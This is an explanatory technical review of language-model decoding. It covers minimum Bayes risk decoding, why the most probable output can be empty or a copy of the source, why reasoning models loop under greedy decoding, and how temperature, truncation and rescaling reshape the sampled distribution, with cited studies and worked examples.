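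Newer models have narrowed the advantage of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model. Human raters did not generally prefer MBR with a single utility to greedy decoding, even when automatic metrics other than that utility scored MBR higher. In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an item has not been sent yet, but MBR with either of two utilities produced a fluent translation saying the item is out of stock.

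Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came largely from better fluency, which greedy decoding with a modern model already provides. They also warn that a fluent hallucination can be selected if it occurs in many of the samples. Averaging the rankings from several utility functions reduced this problem and significantly outperformed greedy decoding in human ratings.

Work in 2026 has kept minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and concentrated on the utility. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that results depend mainly on the utility and much less on the task. They also note that measures such as BLEU change if the candidate and the reference are swapped, and they weight the two directions separately. Ordinary MBR is also limited to returning one of its samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026)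 addresses this by representing a language model's answers in a structure suited to the task and computing the best answer there, which outperformed ordinary MBR.

### Which claims survive

The claim that the mode is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution has held up well. Yan and colleagues compared ten translation systems and found that the quality of their MBR translations correlated strongly with that of their random samples (0.975) but not with that of their beam search outputs (−0.143). Ranking the systems by beam search would therefore reveal almost nothing about which had the best distribution. Yoshida and colleagues add that bad modes do not seem to go away with larger models or further training, although they should if they were a reliable sign of a poor model.

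Eikema and Aziz went too far in calling the mode "essentially arbitrary" if that implies that probability is unrelated to quality. Beam search outputs are far more probable than most samples and, in these experiments, usually better. Yan and colleagues' rankings suggest that probability stops predicting quality only among the few most probable outputs.

The models can be defended only in part. Beam search caused much of the shortness and repetitive vocabulary, and it increased the number of copies. But MBR takes both its candidates and its standard of comparison from the learned distribution, so it works only if that distribution is good. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, professional translators rated the large model's translations 4.47 with beam search and 4.67 with MBR, on a scale from 0 to 6. In a repeat with a model a quarter of the size, the rating fell from 4.31 with beam search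 to 3.55 with MBR.

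## What makes the most probable output empty or broken?

An empty output can be the most probable one even when its probability is tiny, so an explanation has to cover both why it gets any noticeable probability and why each good output gets even less. Researchers first looked for the cause in training settings and contaminated data. Yoshida and colleagues later worked out how little contamination it takes to make a bad output the most probable one under a perfectly trained model.

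### Label smoothing and the shared end token

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) report that their German-to-English model, decoding with a beam of 512, returned an empty output for 52.5% of 200 test sentences. This was puzzling because they had removed every pair with an empty sentence from their English-German training data, so training should have pushed probability away from empty outputs.

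The first suspected cause was label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. Label smoothing sets a slightly lower target, here 0.9, and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary to keep the model from becoming overconfident. This slightly reduces the probability at every token, so the reductions add up over a long translation.

| German to English | Human translation, average log-probability per token | The same over 20 tokens | Empty translation, log-probability | Empty outputs |
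|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 | 43.0% |
| With label smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 | 52.5% |

For a typical translation of 20 tokens, smoothing makes the empty output more probable than the human translation. It does this by lowering the human translation's probability, since the empty output's probability also falls slightly. The same reversal happens without smoothing, but at a greater length. On these averages, the human translation falls behind the empty one at 19 tokens with smoothing and at 23 without it, and 43% of the outputs were empty even in the unsmoothed model. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) likewise reports that smoothing usually, though not always, makes the empty output outscore beam search's translation more often. The problem became rarer with an output layer that can give a token a probability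 of exactly zero.

The end-of-sentence token mattered more. Every training sentence ends with this token, whatever its length. The model represents the token by a single vector, and the token's probability at each position depends on how well that vector matches the network's internal state at that position. Because the vector is the same everywhere, learning to stop after 15, 20 or 25 words also gives some probability to stopping before the first word. In the smoothed German-to-English model, stopping immediately was almost 4,000 times more probable than the least likely first word, although no training sentence was empty.

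Shi and colleagues tested this by using 512 end tokens, one for each sentence length. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the log-probability of the empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7. The new tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, but that cannot explain the drop in empty outputs, because removing smoothing altogether had left 43% of outputs empty. The translations were still too short, at 74% of the reference length.

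Uncertainty about length makes empty outputs more common. In English-to-German training data, source sentences of the same length have translations of many different lengths. Training only on the most common target lengths for each source length reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and a stricter filter reduced them to 1%. The filter probably also removed some badly matched sentence pairs, so predictable length may not explain the whole drop.

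### Copied sentences in the training data

The most probable output can also be a copy of the source sentence. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) noticed a cluster of outputs with very high probability and very low BLEU scores, and found that the model had repeated the source in them. The cause was in the training data, where between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" in two standard datasets were largely copies of the source, mostly as a by-product of collecting text from the web.

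"Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation" measured the effect of copies by replacing some translations in a clean English-German training set with their source sentences. With 1% copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. With 10%, BLEU more than halved for every decoder tested except greedy decoding.

Wide beams find copies, as they find empty translations, because they keep outputs whose first token is improbable. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, roughly the rate of copying in the data, but after about three copied words it gave the remaining words probabilities close to 1. A copy that stays in the beam through the first steps therefore soon becomes more probable than the real translations, whose probability keeps falling with each word.

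Cleaning the data reduced the damage, as did a decoding rule that discarded any finished output overlapping the source by half or more, and using both worked best. Beam search was correctly finding more probable outputs, so the rule's success does not show that the decoder was faulty. Ott and colleagues add that the model might not be faulty either. If no single good translation is as common as copying, a model that matches its data perfectly will still rank the copy first.

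But their models did not match the data perfectly. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two random samples from the model scored only 28.6. The model spread its probability over too many different texts. This lowers the probability of each good translation and may make a copy more likely to be the most probable output.

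### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues turned this possibility into a general argument. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, and 10 bad ones. A share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, the noise rate, contains a bad output picked evenly from the ten. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives each good output the probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$. A good output is the mode as long as

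$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N} > \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

Multiplying both sides by $10N$ gives $10 - 10\varepsilon > N\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\varepsilon < \frac{10}{N+10}$$

A simple sentence might have 20 good translations, which makes the limit 10/30, so a third of the data would have to be junk for the mode to be bad. The abstract of a scientific paper can be written in far more ways. If its wording involves 100 independent choices between two options, then $N$ is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and the noise rate has to stay below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$ for the mode to be good.

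No real data set is that clean. Even if only one example in a trillion were bad, each bad output would still be about $10^{17}$ times more probable than any particular good abstract. Random sampling from the same model would produce a bad output once in a trillion draws.

The noise is dangerous because it takes so few forms, which concentrates its probability on a few outputs. Random misspellings differ from text to text, so their probability is spread out, and they harm sampling instead. Copying is an extreme case because each input has exactly one copy. If 1% of the data are copies and the remaining probability is split equally among more than 99 translations, the copy is the most probable output.

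The argument proves that a bad mode is not evidence of bad training, but not that the bad modes of real models come from their data. The empty modes that Shi and colleagues studied clearly do not. Yoshida and colleagues also attribute the empty modes of one of their own models, which completes short stories and was trained on clean text, to model error. But the argument applies whatever the source of the small probability. Misplaced probability on the end token can make an empty output the most probable one, just as junk in the data can. In both cases, the more good alternatives there are, the less probability a bad output needs to be the mode.

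### Exact search on larger models

If this argument is right, bad modes should be common where many answers are acceptable and rare where few are. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues modified Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to use less memory, so that it could run on models with 7 billion parameters. They searched a Chinese-to-English translation model, a small GPT-2 model that adds a final sentence to a story, and three versions of LLaMA-7B. The basic LLaMA was trained only to continue text, while Alpaca and Guanaco were fine-tuned, or trained further, on instructions or conversations with full responses.

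| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Typical probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Story model | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

The story model gave the empty output about four times the probability that LLaMA did, but its most probable output was empty less than half as often. It had to write only one short sentence, which leaves far fewer possibilities than an open-ended answer, so a single good output could still be more probable than the empty one.

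The same effect appeared within a single translation model as source sentences got longer. Empty modes became more common, even though the model gave the empty output a lower probability. That probability fell only moderately, while the probability of any particular translation shrinks with every added token. At the average rate in the unsmoothed German-to-English model above, ten more tokens make a translation about 55 times less probable. Empty modes also became more common in the LLaMA models as reference answers got longer, while the empty output's probability fell or stayed about the same.

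The type of question also mattered. When LLaMA's mode was a real text, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. The prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were mostly open-ended. Some non-empty modes were still broken. LLaMA often repeated the prompt, Guanaco often returned part of it, and for 46 of 1,000 prompts Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

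### What lies beneath the empty mode

If a few bad strings are more probable than a large number of good ones, excluding the bad strings should make the most probable remaining output a good one. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The empty output was only about five times more probable than this usable translation.

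In randomly chosen examples, modes of a fixed length were nearly always fluent and on topic unless the length was too short for a complete sentence. They were not always accurate. One source sentence described a discussion about how to treat pool water that had turned green, but in its 12-token mode the speakers turn the pool green themselves. The search was too slow for anything longer than 12 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about paragraphs.

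Fixing the length cannot exclude every bad output. A copy of the source is about as long as a good translation, and so passes any test of length. Yoshida and colleagues therefore generalise the idea to any attribute $a$, such as "not broken", and look for the most probable output that has it. Exact search was impractical here, so they trained a classifier to estimate from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have the attribute. Beam search then ranks each partial output by

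$$\log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log P(a \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens. They applied this to the basic LLaMA-7B, which had no training in following instructions. Human raters preferred the guided answer for 55.0% of 248 prompts and ordinary beam search's answer for 30.5%. The gain was not just a matter of avoiding empty answers, because the guided search also usually scored higher when ordinary beam search had returned some text.

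This is weaker evidence than the fixed-length results because the classifier's labels came from a reward model trained to rate answers. The classifier was therefore selecting for general quality as well as for the absence of faults, so part of the improvement may come from the reward model's ratings rather than from a good mode hidden in LLaMA.

### Better training or a less ambiguous task?

Another way to separate the explanations is to reduce the model's errors and see whether the problem goes away. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, He, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained translation models without label smoothing or other safeguards against overfitting. They then tested the models on 2,000 sentences from the training data, where the models predicted about 95% of tokens correctly. They required exact search to return outputs at least a quarter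 as long as the source, which ruled out empty ones.

| BLEU | Beam search, $K = 5$ | Exact search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, new sentences | 30.49 | 27.33 | −3.16 |
| English to German, training sentences | 53.80 | 52.47 | −1.33 |
| German to English, new sentences | 35.70 | 32.80 | −2.90 |
| German to English, training sentences | 60.23 | 58.51 | −1.72 |

The loss from exact search roughly halved but did not disappear. He and colleagues conclude that the problem persists even when model errors are very small, but the test does not quite show that. If each token is right 95% of the time, a 30-token sentence is entirely right only about 21% of the time, and a model that had memorised its training sentences would score far above 60 BLEU on them. The result fits the view that model error accounts for a good part of the problem, but it does not establish what a perfect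 model would do.

*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* uses an artificial language of about 12 million possible texts, small enough to list in full. Because the researchers built the true distribution themselves, they could see at which stage its most probable texts were lost. Some were already hard to recover from the training sample, before any model was trained. Training made the most probable texts considerably harder to recover when the language mixed regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, as the researchers think real data do.

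The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They trained the same type of network for translation and for grammar correction, without label smoothing. Different people's corrections of a sentence tend to be similar, unlike their translations. In translation, wide beams again lowered quality, and even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, quality levelled off as beams widened but did not fall, beams wider than 10 always found the mode, and the modes were not too short. The most probable correction had a probability of 40% on average.

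These results show that this kind of network does not always produce bad modes, but they do not fully isolate the cause. A corrected sentence is about as long as the original, so grammar correction removes most of the uncertainty about length, which Shi and colleagues blamed, along with the uncertainty about wording.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning made the empty output less probable, in Guanaco's case by a factor of about 44. It also concentrates probability on fewer answers. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models before and after the models were trained to be helpful and safe. This training reduced the number two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Each remaining answer is then more probable, so a bad string needs more probability to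 outrank it.

But fine-tuning does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a model had the equivalent of only 1.2 equally likely tokens to choose from at every step. A 100-token answer could still take about 80 million equally likely forms ($1.2^{100}$), so ten bad strings could each be more probable than any one of those answers with a combined probability of just over one in ten million. At 200 tokens, a combined probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$ would be enough. Length also limits how much separate end tokens can help. They made the empty translation vastly less probable, but if real translations kept losing probability at the earlier rate, the empty one would still become more probable than them at around 60 tokens. Fine-tuning can also add bad strings, and Alpaca's placeholder presumably came from its fine-tuning data.

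Nobody seems to have published an exact search for the mode, the single most probable output, of a chat model from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is computation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model. Zenn and Geiping (2026) provide indirect evidence in *When are likely answers right?*, which compares repeated answers to the same prompt from Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. On average, the more probable answers were no more likely to be correct, except on a set of mathematics problems. So even where a newer model's mode is a complete and fluent answer, its high probability is a poor reason to trust it over the model's other answers.

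## Why do models loop when decoding has little randomness?

Greedy decoding and narrow beam search usually avoid the empty outputs that exact search finds. On long texts, though, their output often starts sensibly and then repeats one phrase until the software cuts it off.

### Repetition in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, got stuck in loops. The model continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and they counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such an ending in 73.66% of texts, and beam search with a width of 16 did so in 28.94%. The rate for ancestral sampling was 0.22%, close to the 0.28% in human writing.

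These frequencies suggest that the decoder causes the loops, since looping texts are very rare in the learned distribution and greedy decoding makes them over 300 times more common. But the average token had a probability of about 68% in the beam search texts and about 8% in human ones, so the model gives loops a higher probability than human text. The loops are therefore not search errors, and a better search would not remove them. Beams of 64 or more avoided loops only because the most probable continuation they found was empty.

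The model also gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, even randomly chosen ones. Holtzman and colleagues suspected the cause was in language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely write long runs of predictable words. They doubted that training larger models in the same way would solve the problem.

### Text that never ends

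Some loops would continue forever without a length limit. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this can happen even if the model's distribution contains only texts that end.

Suppose that at every step a model gives the word "a" a probability of 60%, "b" 39% and the end token 1%. Ancestral sampling eventually stops, after 99 words on average. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever, because the end token never ranks first. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ and top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ also never stop, because both discard the end token at every step. Beam search with a width of 2 runs forever too, because at each step two unfinished candidates score above every finished one. Yet the model's mode, its most probable complete text, is the empty text, with a probability of 1%.

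The proof covers any decoder that chooses from only part of the vocabulary at each step. It shows only that endless output is possible, so Welleck and colleagues also tested how common it is in trained models. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia and found that 37.91% of its greedy continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. In older recurrent networks, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, the rate was 12.35% for one design and 1.53% for another. Every ancestral sample from those networks ended within that limit.

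One of their remedies changes the decoder so that top-k and top-p sampling always keep the end token. Another changes the model so that the end token's probability rises with every step. In GPT-2, the second remedy cut the share of unfinished texts to zero but made the model worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Neither remedy prevents repetition before the text ends. *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation* (Kulikov, 2022) accordingly treats repetition and non-termination as separate problems, although the first can lead to the second.

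### Students that loop more than their teachers

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

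Most of these models came from distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate texts written by a larger teacher. Every model looped under greedy decoding:

| Model | Answers that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| The same, 7B | 49% |
| The same, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B (student of QwQ-32B) | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B (student of QwQ-32B) | 10% |
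| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 4% |

The comparison between student and teacher is the strongest evidence about the cause. Both used the same decoder, so a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning. Looping was also more common on harder problems, which supports the same explanation. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, partly because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would present it.

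The link with model size is less settled. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. They report no significant relationship between looping and either size or distillation. But their results differ between loops of digits and loops of sentences. In the Qwen3 family, sentence loops fell from 10.43% of answers at 8 billion parameters to 4.29% at 32 billion, while digit loops rose from 18.86% to 26.43%. Sentence loops also fell with size in the distilled Qwen models. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since solving an AIME problem involves far more argument than long division does.

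### When a hard step competes with an easy one

Pipis and colleagues explain how a learning error can produce a loop. At a given point in a solution, the teacher usually takes the next useful step but sometimes restates something earlier. The student may not have learned to recognise the details that determine the useful step, but it can easily imitate the restating.

Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and restates 30% of the time. There are five kinds of situation, all equally common, and each calls for a different useful step. If the student cannot tell the situations apart, it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Write $q_0$ for its probability of restating and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for its probabilities of the $n$ useful steps. With $p$ as the teacher's rate of restating, training minimises

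$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The minimum, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, is at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$, so the student does best by matching each step's average frequency. Restating keeps its 30%, but each useful step gets only 70% / 5 = 14%, because it is the right one in only a fifth of the situations. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always take the useful step, but the student always restates. If restating leads back to the same choice, the student loops. Even three situations would be enough, since 70% / 3 is about 23%, which is still below 30%.

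For ordinary text, this argument applies directly only when the competing steps begin with different tokens, a condition the paper does not address. A step in a proof is many tokens long, and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five useful steps began with "Therefore", that word would have a probability of 70%, and greedy decoding would choose it over restating.

Pipis and colleagues observed this condition in an artificial task where every step is one token. A small Transformer had to navigate a graph with a fork of five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each point, the training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The model failed to learn which branch was right and went back and forth between the start and the fork. Its accuracy with greedy decoding was 5.48%, well below the 20% expected from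 guessing a branch. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose the right one and stopped looping.

A real example looks similar. OpenThinker3-1.5B was given a probability problem about letters grouped into two-letter words and ended up repeating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 classified 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's as containing a key insight for solving the problem.

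### Small errors that recur

Loops can also arise when no part of the task is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training examples chose among the five branches at random, went back to the start after a wrong one and tried again. The ideal model gives each branch 20%. A trained model's probabilities are slightly off, for instance with one branch at 22%, and greedy decoding then picks that branch every time.

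The model's errors do harm because they tend to persist from one visit to the next. Its top choice was the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits to the fork, so greedy decoding usually took the same branch again instead of trying a different one. Its second choice was the same on 60.29%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the persistence cannot come only from the model copying its own earlier moves. Under greedy decoding, the model visited the most visited branch 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases.

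OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, identified the resulting contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. When its teacher model continued from the first contradiction with greedy decoding, it corrected the mistake every time.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop has begun, the repeated text makes further repetition more likely. In two looping answers from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token looked normal at the start of the final loop and then rose towards 1. Repeated text can also make a better model loop. In the problem about 22, the student later got stuck repeating the same few sums. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, it got stuck every time too.

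A few looping examples in the training data are enough to create this effect. In the graph task with the hard fork, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop between start and fork. The model's probability of returning to the start then rose towards 1 as it kept looping, but did not rise without those examples. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models may learn the same behaviour during their initial training, because ordinary web text contains some passages that repeat many times.

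Duan and colleagues found that sentence loops begin with the model rephrasing the same idea, often after words such as "But" or "Wait", and repeating itself exactly only later. They trained a detector on the model's internal activity that predicted 64% to 76% of these loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, which is a lot for a system that would interrupt those answers.

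### What a higher temperature changes

Most developers of reasoning models recommend against low temperatures. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, for instance, advises keeping the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping. Users cannot always choose the temperature. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that the setting has no effect on two newer Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

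The five-way choice above shows the effects and limits of temperature. The table treats each step as a single token and leaves out the fact that repeated text makes further repetition more likely.

| Temperature | Restating | The right step | Restating ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 0.0006% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 almost eliminates the loop, but the student still gives the right step a probability of only 14%, compared with the teacher's 70%. No temperature can raise that probability above one in six, the value it approaches as all six options become equally likely. The decoder therefore determines whether the learning error appears as a loop, but it cannot correct the error.

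At higher temperatures, the looping in open reasoning models largely disappeared, but the students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. In a version of the graph task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 used 67.4 tokens on average and reached the goal in 72.25% of cases. A perfect learner would need 24.6 tokens on average and would almost always reach the goal. Where the errors were small, as with the five equally good branches, a temperature of 1 was enough to raise accuracy to about 99%, with answers no longer than a perfect learner's.

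Some loops persist under sampling. Duan and colleagues found loops of digits at temperature 1. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a looser kind of loop, in which a model resumes from a step it already rejected. A substantial share of failed AIME attempts contained such loops under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling, though larger models had fewer. Counting exact repeats, as Pipis and colleagues did, can miss these looser loops.

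### Training against loops

If looping comes from the learned distribution, training should be able to reduce it. An early method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of chosen bad continuations, such as repeated phrases. Kulikov reports that it significantly reduced repetition and made the text more natural. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) applies the method to loops collected from the model's own answers.

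Newer work mostly uses preference training, which raises the probability of a good continuation relative to a bad one. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, compared it with changes to the decoder in a system that explains banking software. A penalty on words already used worked on only one of three kinds of loop. Preference training and beam search both worked on all three, but beam search did so only if it stopped as soon as it had five finished candidates. Without that rule, 60% of outputs still repeated. *DeLoop* (2026) applies the same kind of training to AI agents that repeat an action.

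The largest reported reductions come from training on the single token at which a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that loops on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of its models. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a fall from 13.8% to 1.2% with the same method. It traces the loops to the preceding training stage, in which the models learn to imitate example answers. This fits the explanation that learning errors cause loops, since the student models in the AIME experiments also acquired their errors through imitation.

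Training can make a loop less probable without teaching the missing step. If training removed the 30% probability of restating and divided it equally among the five useful steps, each would have a 20% probability. The student would stop looping but take the right step only one time in five. But Liquid AI reports better test scores after the training and credits the reduction in loops, so its model could evidently solve some problems once it stopped repeating itself.

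Pipis and colleagues suggest changing the examples the student imitates. In the task with five equally good branches, they made the training examples slightly favour untried branches. Greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal. For steps that are hard to learn, they propose adding short hints where the student predicts its teacher badly, but they have not tested this on a reasoning model.

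## What do temperature, truncation and sampling software do to the distribution?

Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids most loops, but over a long text it is almost certain to pick some implausible tokens.

### Small errors add up over a long text

Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with stories of 100 words. They suppose that all good stories are equally likely and that each word is then misspelled with probability 1/10. Samples from a model that learned this distribution perfectly would contain ten misspellings on average, and the chance of a clean story would be $0.9^{100}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 38,000. (The paper prints $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Yet the mode is a clean story, because the right spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling.

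Lowering the temperature and truncating the distribution both reduce misspellings. Suppose each word has only two possible spellings, one right and one wrong. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the error rate per word from 10% to 1.2%, so 29% of stories have no misspellings. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ removes every misspelling, because the right spelling alone has a probability of 90%, which meets the threshold.

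A misspelling in this example does no further harm, but in a real model one bad token can spoil the text that follows. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) demonstrates this with a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous four using phrase counts from its training text. The model's samples made sense locally, but mixing in an equal probability for every word in the vocabulary turned the text to nonsense as soon as one of the added words came up. The preceding four words then formed a phrase that was not in the training text, so the model had no useful counts for predicting the next word.

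### Where the errors come from and why truncation removes them

Hewitt and colleagues argue that neural models mix in a similar distribution during training. The penalty for a word that the model gave probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A model that rules out a word and then meets it in the training text would pay an enormous penalty, so the safe course is to give every word a little probability. They write the model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

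$$P_\text{model} = \lambda P_\text{true} + (1 - \lambda)\, Q$$

Here $Q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation is then an attempt to undo the mixing by keeping only words with nonzero probability under $P_\text{true}$.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) identifies another cause in the network's design. A model computes tens of thousands of token probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible distribution exactly, however well developers train it.

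They also prove that a high enough threshold removes every wrong token. Suppose the model never gives a token less than a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that can come next sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for all the wrong tokens together, so a decoder that samples only tokens with a model probability above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ will never pick a wrong one.

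The proof explains why truncation works, but its guarantee does not cover the thresholds used in practice. If a model understates some probabilities by 5%, the guarantee requires a threshold of 5%, which would discard most of a typical vocabulary, including many good continuations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.09%. The guarantee would hold there only if the model understated no probability by more than 0.09%, and no real model is that accurate. Low thresholds probably work because thousands of wrong tokens share the misplaced probability, so each one has very little.

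In Hewitt and colleagues' comparison, truncation mattered most for weak models. They used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. Switching from plain sampling to top-p raised the smallest GPT-2 model's score from 0.589 to 0.878, and the largest model's from 0.882 to about 0.94.

### Good words that top-p discards

In the artificial example with 49 outputs, top-p sampling removed a bad answer that held 4% of the probability, but it also removes good continuations. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%. With $p = 0.95$, that word alone reaches the threshold, so top-p discards every other continuation, including the surnames of other people called Donald. In general, top-p can discard a word with a probability of almost $1 - p$, which is high for one word in a vocabulary of 50,000.

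Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which discards words below a probability threshold and lowers that threshold when many words are plausible. It allows several continuations after "Donald". In a test with long documents, human raters preferred η-sampling's text in 53% of comparisons and top-p's in 40%. Discarding alternatives also makes it harder for a model to stop repeating itself. When a prompt already repeated a phrase, GPT-2 Large continued the repetition in 47% of top-p samples and 26% of η-samples.

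Given a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, whereas η-sampling's looser rule also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Strict truncation may therefore suit factual answers. Hewitt and colleagues warn that, in open-ended text, any truncation method could stop a model from mentioning topics and names that are already rare.

### How rescaling changes the odds between texts

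Rescaling the probabilities of the tokens that remain after truncation at each step changes the relative probabilities of whole texts. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) gives an example with top-k sampling and $k = 2$. After "The cat sat on", the two most probable words are "the" at 30% and "a" at 10%. Each has two permitted continuations, which makes four permitted texts with probabilities of 18%, 6%, 1% and 1%.

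The permitted texts have a total probability of 26%, and "a fence" has 1%, which is 1/26 of that total, or 3.8%. But the decoder rescales at each word, so it picks "a" with probability 10/40 and then "fence" with probability 1/2, and produces "a fence" 12.5% of the time. The increase is so large because the two words permitted after "a" originally had only 20% of the probability at that point. Rescaling at each word favours texts that pass through points where the decoder discards a lot of probability.

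Top-p sampling keeps tokens whose total probability is at least $p$, so rescaling multiplies each kept token's probability by at most $1/p$. For $p = 0.9$, this can multiply the probability of a 100-token text by up to $(1/0.9)^{100}$, or about 38,000. Another text of the same length may have a factor close to 1 if the kept tokens had nearly all the probability at every step.

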